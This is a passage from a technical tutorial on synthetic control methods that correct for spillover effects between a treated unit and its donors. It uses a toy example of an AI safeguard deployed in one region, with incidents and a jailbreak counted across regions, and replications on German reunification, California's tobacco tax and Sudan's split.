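If the analyst knows that the safeguard in region A affected region B, they can keep B in the donor pool and remove the error it causes. That error is B's weight multiplied by the spillover effect on B. The analyst already has the weight, and the inclusive synthetic control method of Di Stefano and Mellace estimates the spillover effect by building a second synthetic control for B.

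B's past resembles A's, so synthetic B will usually include A, where the safeguard is running. Each region's estimate then contains an error that depends on the effect in the other region, so the method has to solve for both effects together.

### Solving for both effects

The procedure has four steps:

1. Build synthetic A from all the other regions, including B, and calculate A's gap after the safeguard starts.
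2. Build synthetic B from all the other regions, including A, and calculate B's gap.
3. Write each gap as a combination of the two true effects, using the weights from the first two steps.
4. Solve the two equations.

In the displacement case, 4 incidents move to B, which leaves 30 in A, 44 in B and 40 in each of C and D. Synthetic A is 50% B, 30% C and 20% D, and A's gap is −12. Suppose the mix that best tracks B's past is 40% A, 30% C and 30% D. Synthetic B then has 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.3 × 40 = 36 incidents, and B's gap is 44 − 36 = +8. This is twice the true spillover effect of +4, because the fall of 10 in A lowered synthetic B by 4.

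Write $\tau$ for the direct effect on A and $s$ for the spillover effect on B. The two gaps are

$$-12 = \tau - 0.5\,s, \qquad 8 = s - 0.4\,\tau.$$

Adding half of the second equation to the first gives $-8 = 0.8\,\tau$, so the direct effect is −10. The second equation then gives a spillover effect of 8 − 4 = +4, and both estimates are correct.

For any pair of regions, let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the two gaps, $w$ the weight of B in synthetic A, and $l$ the weight of A in synthetic B. The solution is

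$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{g_A + w\,g_B}{1 - w\,l}, \qquad \hat{s} = \frac{g_B + l\,g_A}{1 - w\,l}.$$

The numerator of the first fraction adds back the harm that B seems to have received. This adds back too much, because part of B's gap came from the fall in A. Dividing by $1 - wl$ offsets the excess.

The table applies the formula to the four cases from earlier.

| What the safeguard does | Gap in A | Gap in B | Corrected direct effect | Corrected effect on B | Total effect |
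|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affects A only | −10 | +4 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Displaces 4 incidents to B | −12 | +8 | −10 | +4 | −6 |
| Also prevents 4 in B | −8 | 0 | −10 | −4 | −14 |
| Moves 8 incidents from A to B | −12 | +11.2 | −8 | +8 | 0 |

The correction distinguishes the second case from the fourth, which ordinary synthetic control could not do. B's own gap does not reliably show whether the safeguard affects B, because the gap is +4 when the safeguard has no effect there and zero when it prevents 4 incidents.

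With more suspected donors, the analyst builds a synthetic control for each and gets one equation per region. Collect the gaps in a vector $g$ and the unknown effects in a vector $e$. Then

$$g = \Omega\, e,$$

where $\Omega$ has ones on its diagonal and, elsewhere in each row, minus the weights that the region's synthetic control gives to A and the other suspected donors. With ordinary weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, the system always has a unique solution if every one of these synthetic controls includes at least one clean donor. If the analyst suspects every donor, there is no unique solution. Raising all the effects by the same amount would leave every gap unchanged.

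The method allows the effect on each listed donor to have any size and either sign, and to change from month to month. Cao and Dowd also keep affected donors in the pool, but assume a pattern for how the effect spreads. The list can also include a region that introduced its own safeguard. The estimates then describe the combined effect of all the safeguards, so the estimate for A would include any effect of the other region's safeguard on A.

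### When the list is wrong

Suppose the safeguard also displaces 2 incidents to C, but the analyst believes C is clean and lists only B. C now has 42 incidents. A's gap becomes −12.6 and B's becomes +7.4, and the corrected direct effect is

$$\frac{-12.6 + 0.5 \times 7.4}{0.8} = -11.1.$$

This is closer to −10 than the uncorrected −12.6, but about the same as the −11.2 from dropping B and using 60% C and 40% D. The estimate of the total effect is worse, because the correction puts the spillover on B at +3 and leaves out the spillover on C. As a result, the safeguard seems to prevent about 8 incidents overall when it prevents 4.

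The error is larger than C's weight of 0.3 would suggest. Substituting the regions' outcomes into the formula shows why: B's outcome after the start date cancels out, leaving

$$\hat{\tau} = Y_A - 0.56\,Y_C - 0.44\,Y_D.$$

The correction has in effect replaced B with a mixture of other regions, which nearly doubles C's weight. Di Stefano and Mellace point out that any method that makes no assumption about the effect on B must end up comparing A only with clean donors. B still helps, but only because its past influences how much weight C and D receive.

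Adding C to the list would fix the problem in this month. D would then be the only clean donor, so the method would compare A with D and give −10, whatever the other weights were. But in the month when the jailbreak arrives, comparing A with D gives +3, as it did when the forecast screen rejected B and C.

Di Stefano and Mellace recommend listing donors that have substantial weight and that the intervention could plausibly have affected. They suggest repeating the analysis with a short list of the most exposed donors and a longer list of all those plausibly affected.

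### When the fit is wrong

A correct list removes the contamination completely, however well or badly the synthetic controls fit. It doesn't remove the ordinary mismatch between a region and its synthetic control. Let $m_A$ be the number of incidents by which synthetic A would have exceeded A if no region had the safeguard, and $m_B$ the same for B. The error in the corrected direct effect is

$$-\frac{m_A + w\,m_B}{1 - w\,l}.$$

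So B needs a good synthetic control as well as A. Researchers usually check the fit only for the treated unit.

The jailbreak example shows how the correction can make the estimate worse. Without the safeguard, the jailbreak would have raised A to 53 incidents, B to 60 and C to 50, and left D at 40. Synthetic A would match A perfectly, but synthetic B would have only 0.4 × 53 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 = 48.2 incidents. B reacts more strongly to the jailbreak than any other region, so no average of the others can reach 60. When the safeguard displaces 4 incidents to B, the gaps are −12 in A and +19.8 in B. The correction counts B's strong reaction to the jailbreak as displaced harm and gives an estimate of −2.6, while the uncorrected estimate of −12 is much closer to the true −10.

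The factor $1/(1 - wl)$, which Di Stefano and Mellace call the amplification factor, multiplies any mismatch. In the four-region example it is 1/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 1.25, so it enlarges mismatches by a quarter. It grows quickly when two regions rely heavily on each other. If synthetic A were 95% B and 5% C, and synthetic B were 95% A and 5% D, the factor would be 10.3, and the corrected estimate would compare A with a mixture of 51% C and 49% D. That mixture would deserve little trust, since neither C nor D had more than 5% of the weight in either fit. Raising C's share of synthetic A from 5% to 6%, and lowering B's to 94%, would raise C's share of the final comparison from 51% to 56%.

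Di Stefano and Mellace offer a simplified version that avoids the amplification. The analyst builds synthetic B from clean donors only, so A's effect can't enter it and $l$ is zero. If the best such mix is half C and half D, synthetic B has 40 incidents and B's gap is +4. The corrected effect on A is then −12 + 0.5 × 4 = −10. This is equivalent to replacing B with synthetic B inside synthetic A. However, synthetic B may fit worse without A.

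### German reunification

Di Stefano and Mellace applied their method to the 2015 study of German reunification by Abadie and colleagues. That study compares output per head, in 2002 dollars, in West Germany and 16 other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1960 to 2003. Di Stefano and Mellace listed only Austria as affected, and used the example to demonstrate a rule for choosing whether to drop the affected donors, apply the full correction or apply the simplified one.

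The analyst first checks the weights of the suspected donors and can drop those with little weight. Austria's weight of 0.42 is too large for that. German reunification might also have affected France through trade, but France has zero weight, so it can't contaminate the estimate.

The next two steps measure how much worse the fit is without the suspected donors. Dropping Austria raised synthetic West Germany's total mismatch on characteristics such as schooling and trade from 0.26 to 1.50 standard deviations, and its typical error in tracking West Germany's output before reunification from 119 dollars to 261. Under the rule, two fits are comparable if their errors differ by less than 25 percent, and the fit without the suspected donors is substantially worse if its error is more than 50 percent larger. Di Stefano and Mellace admit that these cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary. They prefer to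 fit the weights on the first two thirds of the pre-treatment period and test them on the rest. On that test, the errors were 93 dollars with Austria and 358 without.

When dropping donors does this much damage, the rule is to correct the estimate instead, and the choice of correction depends on the amplification factor. The full correction is acceptable if the factor is below about 1.25. Above that, the analyst should use the simplified correction if clean donors alone give good synthetic controls for the listed donors, and otherwise reconsider the list. The factor in the four-region example is right at this limit. In the German example, synthetic Austria is one third West Germany, so the factor is 1/(1 − 0.42 × 0.33) = 1.16, which is low enough for the full correction.

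The table gives the estimated effects on output per head, in dollars. In the second row, synthetic West Germany excludes Austria and synthetic Austria excludes West Germany.

| Method | West Germany, 1990 | West Germany, 2003 | West Germany, average 1990–2003 | Austria, average 1990–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | +8 | −3,372 | −1,570 | +304 |
| Other country dropped | −491 | −4,560 | −2,387 | +418 |
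| Full correction | −83 | −3,529 | −1,677 | −254 |
| Simplified correction | −107 | −3,026 | −1,394 | +418 |

The full correction increases West Germany's estimated average loss by 107 dollars, or about 7 percent. Abadie (2021) had predicted a change in this direction if reunification also harmed Austria. The 107 dollars is Austria's weight times its estimated loss (0.42 × 254), so it is only as reliable as the Austrian estimate.

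The Austrian estimate is fragile. Before the correction, Austria seems to gain 304 dollars, because its synthetic control includes West Germany, whose own loss lowers the synthetic outcome. After the full correction, Austria seems to lose 254 dollars. But in the simplified version, which leaves West Germany out of synthetic Austria, Austria seems to gain 418 dollars, and the correction changes West Germany's estimated loss in the opposite direction. Di Stefano and Mellace consider an Austrian gain implausible and trust the full correction more. They have some evidence for preferring it. When they fitted synthetic Austria on 1960–1979 and tested it on the 1980s, its typical error was 206 dollars with West Germany and 387 without. Over the whole earlier period, though, the version without West Germany fitted slightly better (181 against 195).

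They also had to weight Austria's predictors differently from West Germany's, because the original procedure fitted Austria badly. They based that decision only on pre-reunification data, but they acknowledge that another analyst could have chosen differently.

Dropping Austria makes the estimated average loss 42 percent larger than the full correction does. Di Stefano and Mellace attribute this to the poor fit. The 1990 estimate supports their explanation, because a loss of 491 dollars is large for a year in which Germany was unified only from October. But the comparison makes dropping donors look worse than it has to be. The full correction also ends up comparing West Germany only with clean countries, mainly Japan (0.28), the United States (0.25) and the Netherlands (0.25). That mixture tracked West Germany's earlier output with a typical error of 139 dollars. It was still available after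 Austria was dropped, but it was not selected by the standard procedure, which chooses weights to match characteristics and not to minimise this error. An analyst who dropped Austria and fitted the remaining countries directly to West Germany's past output would get an error of 139 dollars or less, though those weights might not predict the 1990s any better.

The result depends only modestly on which donors are listed as affected. Adding Switzerland and the Netherlands, the other European countries with noticeable weights, changed the average loss from 1,677 dollars to 1,752.

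The weights are less certain than the correction assumes. In a 2026 paper also called *Synthetic Control*, Abadie and Yucheng Shang replaced the usual numerical search for weights, which can miss the best solution, with an exact calculation. Austria's weight rose to 0.51 and the Netherlands' fell from 0.09 to zero. Their uncorrected estimate of West Germany's average loss was somewhat smaller than the original. Any Austrian loss would distort the uncorrected estimate by about a fifth more at this higher weight than at the original one.

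In *Synthetic Control Method under Interference*, Alipio-Correa (2025) tested for spillovers without estimating an effect for any particular country. The test sorts donors into rings by distance from the treated unit and checks whether the nearer rings changed differently after the intervention. It found no sign of spillovers among the 16 original donors, but with so few donors it may have been too weak to detect an effect on one or two of them. It did find a sign of spillovers in a pool of about 150 countries, but that result is hard to interpret because communism collapsed across much of eastern Europe in the same years. If the pool includes Germany's eastern neighbours, they would have changed differently from distant countries even without reunification.

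Di Stefano and Mellace ask researchers to report all four estimates, whichever one the rule selects, because the rule uses the data to choose a method. Any significance test that follows treats that choice as fixed in advance and so understates the uncertainty. In the German case, all four estimates imply that reunification cost West Germany a great deal, but the average cost ranges from about 1,400 to 2,400 dollars a year depending on how one treats Austria.

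### Testing the corrected effects

The placebo test needs correcting too, because A and B can serve as donors for clean regions. If synthetic C is half A and half B, it has 37 incidents in the displacement case, which gives C a gap of +3.

Di Stefano and Mellace first remove the estimated effects from the data. They would add 10 incidents back to A and subtract 4 from B. This returns both to 40, and C's gap disappears. The rest of the test works as before, except that the treated unit's ratio uses its corrected effect and only the clean donors serve as placebos. They test each affected donor separately by putting it in the treated unit's place.

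West Germany had by far the largest ratio. Its p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06, which is the smallest possible with 15 clean countries but still above the usual 5 percent level. Austria's ratio was the second lowest of the 16, which gives a p-value of 15/16. Its estimated loss of 254 dollars is therefore indistinguishable from the gaps estimated for countries assumed to be unaffected by reunification. The same is true of the 107 dollars that this loss adds to West Germany's estimate.

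Di Stefano and Mellace describe the test as a diagnostic without a guaranteed error rate. Any error in the estimated effects carries over into every adjusted outcome, so the placebo gaps are not independent of one another. The correction also amplifies mismatches in the treated unit's effect but not in most of the placebo gaps, which makes the treated unit look more unusual than it is. This matters little when the amplification factor is 1.16, but a factor of 10 could produce a significant result by itself.

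### Replacing affected donors before fitting

Melnychuk (2024), in *Synthetic Controls with Spillover Effects*, proposed a simpler procedure, the iterative method. The analyst builds a synthetic version of each affected donor from unaffected ones, substitutes it for the real donor in the pool, and runs ordinary synthetic control. Since this requires no equations, it also works with estimators whose weights aren't visible.

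Melnychuk tried four variants, which differ in whether the synthetic version also replaces the donor's outcomes from before the intervention and whether donors already replaced can help to build the next one. The main method does both. The variant that does neither is the same as the simplified inclusive method, because it keeps B's real past outcomes for choosing the weights and uses synthetic B only afterwards.

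Melnychuk compared the methods by simulating 100 datasets in each of 384 settings. The datasets had five or nine donors, 10 or 15 periods before the intervention and one after it. The spillover reached 11 to 90 percent of the donors and was 10 to 90 percent as large as the direct effect. The table gives the average squared error in predicting the treated unit's counterfactual. In the first column the hidden factors stay around a fixed level, and in the second they drift.

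| Method | Stable factors | Drifting factors |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.57 | 3.56 |
| Affected donors dropped | 3.99 | 2.59 |
| Cao and Dowd's method | 2.62 | 2.75 |
| Iterative method | 2.47 | 2.56 |
| Inclusive method | 2.42 | 2.54 |

The inclusive method had the lowest error in both columns, but only by a small margin. Melnychuk also found that dropping the affected donors worked about as well as any correction until they made up roughly 60 percent of the pool, and concluded that corrections are worth using only beyond that point.

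The first column probably exaggerates what corrections can do. These simulations match on past outcomes alone. If the analyst replaces B's whole history with a mixture of C and D, any mixture of C, D and the new B is also a mixture of C and D. The iterative method therefore chooses from the same comparisons as dropping B, and it should choose the same one. The two methods nearly tie in the second column, at 2.56 and 2.59. Their large difference in the first, 2.47 against 3.99, must come from something other than how they handle affected donors, perhaps from how the program fitted the weights.

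The results for pools with 90 percent of donors affected raise the same doubt. In these pools, dropping the affected donors did far worse than the inclusive method when the factors were stable. But a pool of nine donors would have only one unaffected donor, and both methods would have to compare the treated unit with it alone.

For German reunification, Melnychuk reports an average loss of about 1,970 dollars with the iterative method and about 1,600 without a correction. The 1,970 seems to be the uncorrected loss plus 371 dollars, the root-mean-square difference between the two methods' estimates. A root mean square is at least as large as the average difference, so the average loss estimated by the iterative method may be smaller than 1,970 dollars.

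In all these simulations, the methods had the correct list of affected donors, and every affected donor had a spillover effect of the same size. Melnychuk did not test what happens when the list is too short or too long, and calls this an important gap, since researchers rarely know which donors a real policy has reached.

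## Correcting the estimate by modelling how the effect spreads

The inclusive method treats the spillover on each listed region as a separate unknown, so it needs at least one clean donor. If a safeguard affects every region, an analyst can sometimes instead assume that the spillovers follow a pattern, such as fading with distance from region A. Cao and Dowd's estimator accepts either a list of affected regions or a pattern. *Identification and Bayesian Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (Sakaguchi and Tagawa, 2024) instead models how outcomes pass from each unit to its neighbours. In each case, the analyst has to supply the list, pattern or map of neighbours.

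### Restoring the old relations between regions

Cao and Dowd build a synthetic control for every region, including the ones they believe are clean. Each has an intercept, a constant that lets the region sit permanently above or below its weighted average. For all regions at once, the relation before the safeguard is

$$\mathbf{y}_t(0) = \mathbf{a} + \mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{y}_t(0) + \mathbf{u}_t.$$

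Bold letters denote vectors and matrices, not regions A and B. The vector $\mathbf{y}_t(0)$ lists every region's counterfactual outcome, $\mathbf{a}$ holds the intercepts, each row of $\mathbf{B}$ holds the weights in one region's synthetic control, and $\mathbf{u}_t$ holds the mismatches.

Once the safeguard starts, the recorded outcomes $\mathbf{Y}_t$ also contain its effects. If the analyst subtracted the right effects, the old relations would return, apart from the usual mismatches. Cao and Dowd write the effects as $\mathbf{e}_t = \mathbf{A}\boldsymbol{\gamma}_t$, where $\boldsymbol{\gamma}_t$ is a short list of unknown numbers and $\mathbf{A}$, which the analyst chooses, turns them into one effect per region. They then pick the numbers that come closest to restoring the old relations, by minimising

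$$\big\lVert (\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{B})(\mathbf{Y}_t - \mathbf{A}\boldsymbol{\gamma}) - \mathbf{a} \big\rVert^2.$$

This is a least-squares regression of the regions' gaps, $\mathbf{g}_t = (\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{B})\mathbf{Y}_t - \mathbf{a}$, on $\mathbf{X} = (\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{B})\mathbf{A}$. The solution is $\hat{\boldsymbol{\gamma}}_t = (\mathbf{X}'\mathbf{X})^{-1}\mathbf{X}'\mathbf{g}_t$.

In the displacement case, the regions have 30, 44, 40 and 40 incidents. Keep the earlier synthetic controls for A, B and C, suppose synthetic D is half B and half C, and set the intercepts to zero. The gaps are then −12, +8, +3 and −2. If the analyst lists only B as affected, the unknowns are the direct effect $\tau$ and the spillover $s$ on B, and the four equations are

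$$-12 = \tau - 0.5s, \quad 8 = s - 0.4\tau, \quad 3 = -0.5\tau - 0.5s, \quad -2 = -0.5s.$$

A direct effect of −10 and a spillover of +4 satisfy all four equations. The inclusive method uses only the first two. Real data contain noise, so no pair of numbers satisfies every equation, and least squares finds the pair that fits them best overall.

The extra equations change which clean regions the analyst compares A with. Here the estimate works out to

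$$\hat{\tau} = Y_A - 0.71\,Y_C - 0.29\,Y_D,$$

whereas the inclusive method put 0.56 on C and 0.44 on D. In the month when the jailbreak arrives, Cao and Dowd's mixture gives −4.1. That is a little better than the inclusive method's −2.6, but still much further from the true −10 than the uncorrected −12.

### Three patterns of spillover

Cao and Dowd give three examples of $\mathbf{A}$. For four regions they could look like this, with rows for A, B, C and D:

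$$\begin{bmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&0 \end{bmatrix} \qquad \begin{bmatrix} 1&0\\0&1\\0&1\\0&0 \end{bmatrix} \qquad \begin{bmatrix} 1&0\\0&e^{-d_B}\\0&e^{-d_C}\\0&e^{-d_D} \end{bmatrix}$$

In the left-hand matrix, only B and C are affected, and their spillovers can be of any size. The middle matrix makes the spillovers for the same two donors equal, which leaves one fewer number to estimate and helps when many donors are affected. In the right-hand matrix, every donor is affected, and donor $j$'s spillover is $b\,e^{-d_j}$, which shrinks exponentially with its distance $d_j$ from A. The analyst estimates only $b$.

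With the distance pattern, the analyst does not need a donor region that is free of spillover. Suppose the factors $e^{-d_j}$ are 1 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.25 for D, and the safeguard prevents 10 incidents in A but adds 4 in B, 2 in C and 1 in D. Regions A to D then record 30, 44, 42 and 41 incidents. Ordinary synthetic control estimates the effect in A as −12.8, while the estimator with the distance pattern gives the correct −10.

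But an analyst who names B and C as affected and assumes D is clean would get −11 from the same data, with spillovers of 3 and 1. Both answers fit all four gaps perfectly. They differ by one incident because the distance pattern implies that D gained one, whereas this analyst assumes it gained none. Using the distance pattern removes the need for a clean donor, but the data can't show whether the pattern is right.

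### When the equations have a solution

The method fails when the spillover is the same on every donor, because of the common-shift problem. If B, C and D each have a spillover of $b$, the four gaps depend only on $\tau - b$, so the method cannot estimate $\tau$ separately from $b$.

Each region can be linked to the donors that carry weight in its synthetic control. Cao and Dowd prove that if a chain of these links leads from every region to every other, the only effects that leave all the gaps unchanged are equal effects in every region, including A. The equations then have a unique solution unless the chosen pattern allows equal effects everywhere, or two sets of unknowns describe the same effects. Neither problem arises with a list that leaves out at least one donor, or with the distance pattern if the distances differ.

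The correction can fail if the regions split into separate groups. Suppose A and B match only each other, and C and D match only each other. Then C and D provide no usable information about A. If the treatment in A also affects B, the equations for A and B involve only $\tau - s$, so they can't separate the effect on A ($\tau$) from the spillover onto B ($s$).

Even when a pattern is solvable, the estimate can be so sensitive to chance that it is nearly useless in practice. In the distance example, one fewer incident in D would change the estimated direct effect by 0.8. With factors of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 instead of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the same difference would change it by 4.4, from −10 to −5.6. mlsynth reports the condition number of $\mathbf{X}'\mathbf{X}$, which becomes large when the estimate is this sensitive.

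### Why more history does not remove the error

Cao and Dowd prove that their estimator is asymptotically unbiased but not consistent. As the record before the intervention grows, the error in the estimated effects approaches

$$\hat{\mathbf{e}}_t - \mathbf{e}_t \approx \mathbf{G}\mathbf{u}_t, \qquad \mathbf{G} = \mathbf{A}(\mathbf{X}'\mathbf{X})^{-1}\mathbf{X}'.$$

A longer record gives better estimates of the weights, but it can't remove the mismatch $\mathbf{u}_t$ in the month being studied. The mismatch averages zero over many months, so the estimates of the effect are right on average, but any single estimate can be noticeably wrong.

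The method assumes that the mismatches behave the same way after the start date as before. This assumption fails if a new jailbreak hits regions unequally, or if a company starts its safeguard in A because incidents there have temporarily jumped. If the assumption holds, the method works even when the fit is imperfect, which is an advantage over results that assume a perfect fit.

Cao and Dowd simulated a true effect of 5 and gave the estimator a list that included every affected donor. The average corrected estimate was within 0.3 of the truth in every setting, but the correction often made individual estimates more variable. It quadrupled the variance in the worst case, which had ten units, drifting factors and two thirds of the donors affected.

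### Two tests

To test whether an effect is real, Cao and Dowd compare it with the effects that the same calculation would have produced in earlier periods, when there was nothing to find. The general statistic is

$$P = (\mathbf{C}\hat{\mathbf{e}}_t - \mathbf{d})'\,\mathbf{W}\,(\mathbf{C}\hat{\mathbf{e}}_t - \mathbf{d}),$$

where $\mathbf{C}$ picks out the effects to test, $\mathbf{d}$ is their value under the null hypothesis, and $\mathbf{W}$ sets how much each one counts. For the hypothesis of no direct effect, $P$ is simply $\hat{\tau}^2$. The analyst computes the same quantity for each earlier period, with $\mathbf{C}\mathbf{G}\hat{\mathbf{u}}_t$ in the brackets, and rejects the hypothesis at the 5 percent level if $P$ is above the 95th percentile of those values. Statisticians call this an end-of-sample test.

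The test needs a fairly long record from before the treatment. With 19 earlier years, as in the California data, an effect is significant only if it is larger than the value for every one of those years. In simulations with only 15 earlier periods, the test gave a false alarm in up to 11 percent of runs. It detected a real effect of 5 in 82 to 99 percent of runs with spillovers, far more often than the placebo test did. Without the spillover correction, it gave false alarms in 18 to 74 percent of runs.

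A second test checks the chosen pattern. It measures how much of the gaps the estimated effects fail to explain,

$$\kappa_{\mathbf{A}} = \big\lVert (\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{B})(\mathbf{Y}_t - \hat{\mathbf{e}}_t) - \mathbf{a} \big\rVert,$$

and compares this with the equivalent figure in earlier periods. Suppose the safeguard adds 4 incidents in B and 2 in C, but the analyst lists only B. The estimated direct effect is −11.4 and $\kappa_{\mathbf{A}}$ is 1.7. With both regions listed, it would be zero. The largest unexplained gap is in D, which is clean, so the test can suggest that something is wrong without showing where.

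The test also misses some errors completely. The distance pattern and the list that gave −10 and −11 both have a $\kappa_{\mathbf{A}}$ of zero, because their effects differ by the same amount in every region. And if the list includes every donor but one, no spillovers can make the test more likely to reject the list.

Cao and Dowd suggest choosing the pattern with the smallest $\kappa_{\mathbf{A}}$, preferably when there are many periods after the intervention. This doesn't help to choose the length of a list. Adding a region to a list can never make the fit worse, so this rule always selects the longest of several nested lists. Their advice to list a donor when in doubt is more useful here. An unnecessary entry makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

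### California's tobacco programme

California voters approved Proposition 99 in 1988, which raised the state's cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack from 1989. Cao and Dowd studied annual cigarette sales per head from 1970 to 2000 in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. They allowed for a separate spillover each year in 13 of these: Alaska, Arizona, the District of Columbia, Florida, Hawaii, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nevada, New Jersey, New York, Oregon and Washington. Abadie and colleagues had excluded all of them except Nevada.

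The corrected estimates for California in the first two years are not distinguishable from zero, while ordinary synthetic control finds a significant fall. Cao and Dowd think this makes sense because smokers are addicted and cut down slowly. A noisier method would also be likely to give this result, and the confidence intervals are wide compared with the ordinary variation before the tax. In later years the corrected and uncorrected estimates are close. The largest fall, 18.96 packs per head, came in the eleventh year.

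Nevada's largest estimated spillover was a rise of 26.86 packs per head in the second year. Cross-border shopping could explain a rise this large because California had about 25 times as many people as Nevada, so about one extra pack a year for each Californian would be enough. Nevada is the most informative neighbour because Arizona and Oregon raised their own cigarette taxes in 1994 and 1996 and Nevada did not.

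Cao and Dowd then asked how large a spillover they would have to have missed for it to account for their results. Their largest positive estimate for California, a rise of 3.71 packs in the second year, could be entirely due to a missed spillover of 17.07 packs in one state, or of 9.66 packs in each of two. Nevada's spillover was larger than either, so that estimate deserves little weight. Because the bias is proportional to the missed spillover, accounting for the fall of 18.96 packs would take a missed spillover of about 87 packs in one state, or 49 in each of two. Eighty-seven packs is about two thirds of what the average donor state sold per head before the tax.

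They did the same for the restricted pool, which drops all 13 units. Its worst-case bias was much larger, but the ranking can reverse. In the four-region example with B listed, each missed incident in C shifts Cao and Dowd's estimate by 0.71 and the restricted estimate by 0.6. Neither method is always less noisy. Both bounds depend only on data from before the intervention, so an analyst can compute them before choosing a method.

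The estimate for California also depends on details that have little to do with spillovers. *Bayesian Spatial Synthetic Control in Python* applied the mlsynth version of the estimator to the 38 donors that Abadie and colleagues used. The average effect was −2.77 packs with the spillover correction, −10.52 with the same method but no correction, and −18.43 with ordinary synthetic control without intercepts. Adding intercepts therefore changed the estimate about as much as correcting for spillovers did.

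### Letting outcomes pass between neighbours

Sakaguchi and Tagawa use a spatial autoregressive model, in which each donor's outcome depends partly on its neighbours' outcomes in the same period. For donor $j$,

$$Y_{jt} = \rho \Big( m_{j1} Y_{1t} + \sum_{k \ge 2} m_{jk} Y_{kt} \Big) + \mathbf{x}_{jt}'\boldsymbol{\beta} + u_{jt}.$$

The map consists of the numbers $m_{jk}$, which set how strongly unit $k$ counts as a neighbour of $j$. The analyst has to fix them in advance. The vector $\mathbf{x}_{jt}$ holds observed characteristics, such as cigarette prices, and $u_{jt}$ covers everything else. The parameter $\rho$ measures how strongly a unit's outcome depends on its neighbours' outcomes. Sakaguchi and Tagawa estimate both $\rho$ and the donor weights from data before the intervention.

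Unlike Cao and Dowd, they need a synthetic control only for the treated unit. But they assume that this synthetic control would reproduce the unit's counterfactual exactly in every period, although its weights may be negative and needn't sum to one. They also assume that the intervention affects the donors only through changes in outcomes. A published jailbreak would violate this assumption, because it can raise incidents in B regardless of the number in A. Finally, $\rho$ must stay the same after the intervention, and the equations must have a unique solution, which the analyst can check.

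Subtracting the model without the intervention from the model with it gives the spillover effects:

$$s_{jt} = \rho \Big( m_{j1}\tau_t + \sum_{k \ge 2} m_{jk} s_{kt} \Big).$$

Outcomes in neighbouring places usually rise and fall together, which makes $\rho$ in this equation positive. Every spillover must then have the same sign as the direct effect or be zero. The analyst has in effect fixed the direction of the spillovers using data from before the intervention, which can't contain any spillovers.

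In the displacement case, suppose that A is B's only neighbour and that C and D have none. If $\rho$ is 0.2, B's spillover under the model is 0.2 times the direct effect, $\tau$. A's gap of −12 must then equal $\tau - 0.5 \times 0.2\,\tau = 0.9\,\tau$, so the estimated direct effect is −13.3 and the estimated spillover is −2.7. The true values are −10 and +4. The corrected estimate of the direct effect is therefore further from the truth than the uncorrected −12, and the estimated spillover indicates a benefit in B when there was harm.

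### Opposite answers about Nevada

For California, Sakaguchi and Tagawa used a map of shared land borders. They estimated $\rho$ at 0.185, with a 95 percent interval from 0.096 to 0.268. Their estimate of the fall in California's sales was somewhat larger than the one ordinary synthetic control gives. They also concluded that the tax reduced sales in Nevada and, to a lesser extent, in Idaho and Utah, whereas Cao and Dowd had found a rise in Nevada.

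The model's structure made this result almost inevitable. Nevada is California's only neighbour among the donors, so its spillover is close to $\rho$ times the effect on California. *Bayesian Spatial Synthetic Control*, a tutorial that uses the original code, reports a $\rho$ of 0.223 and an average effect of −16.59 packs. Their product is −3.70, close to the tutorial's estimate of −3.75 for Nevada. In the Python tutorial, the estimate for Nevada is −5.50 and the corresponding product is −5.33.

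That tutorial suggests that California's anti-smoking campaign may have had an effect across the border. To support the negative sign, it shows that the spillovers account for nearly all of the difference between the corrected and uncorrected estimates, but this follows from the model's algebra and would hold even if the sign were wrong. Cao and Dowd's estimate is better evidence of the sign because it comes from comparing Nevada's sales after the tax with those of other states.

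There are also reasons to doubt the estimate of $\rho$. In a sensitivity check on the California data, Sakaguchi and Tagawa capped it at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and got estimates of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.65. The estimates rose with the cap and none is near 0.185, although they describe the results as stable. A national decline in smoking could also look like influence between neighbours. The model includes a hidden common factor to absorb such trends, but the Python tutorial reports signs that one factor was too few.

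The published intervals may also be too narrow because, according to the Python tutorial, the original code ignores uncertainty about the donor weights. For the average effect on California, long runs with fixed weights gave an interval 0.7 packs wide. The corrected version gave an interval 12.7 packs wide, from −23.0 to −10.3, which still excludes zero.

### The division of Sudan

Sakaguchi and Tagawa also estimated what South Sudan's independence in July 2011 cost the territory of the former united Sudan. They used 29 other African countries as donors and a map based on trade, where Sudan's weight for each country was Sudan's share of that country's trade before the split. Such a map suits a digital product better than a map of borders.

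They estimate that output per head would have been 9.5 percent higher in 2015 without the split, and that by then the yearly losses added up to 34 percent. With $\rho$ at 0.427, they also find losses in countries that traded heavily with Sudan, such as Egypt and Kenya. These estimates have the same weakness as the Nevada one. If a country has no weight in synthetic Sudan, its estimated spillover would be the same whether its economy boomed or collapsed after 2011.

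The estimate for Sudan itself uses 11 years of earlier data. With 29 unrestricted weights, many combinations can match 11 points exactly, so a close fit is weak evidence for the estimate. The 95 percent interval for Burundi's weight runs from −1.08 to 2.42.

### When the map is wrong

Sakaguchi and Tagawa tested their method in simulations where the model always had the correct map. When outcomes passed strongly between neighbours, ordinary synthetic control missed about half of the true effect, while their method was almost exactly right on average. They did not test the method with a wrong map.

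If the map leaves out every link between the treated unit and the donors, all the spillovers in the spillover equation are zero and the correction disappears. If it links A to D instead of to B in the displacement case, with $\rho$ still at 0.2, the estimated direct effect is −12.5 and the model credits the spillover with 2.5 fewer incidents in D. The estimates leave out the true harm in B. A wrong map would usually change the estimate of $\rho$ too, so the error could be larger or smaller than this.

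Cao and Dowd's distance pattern carries a similar risk. They applied it to California, treating all 50 other units as affected and assuming that spillovers decay exponentially with distance. This assumption made the nearest unit's spillover 36 times the farthest one's. They found that nearer places gained more cigarette sales in most years, but they call the exercise illustrative because the decay assumption is strong and debatable.

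### Maps for a digital product

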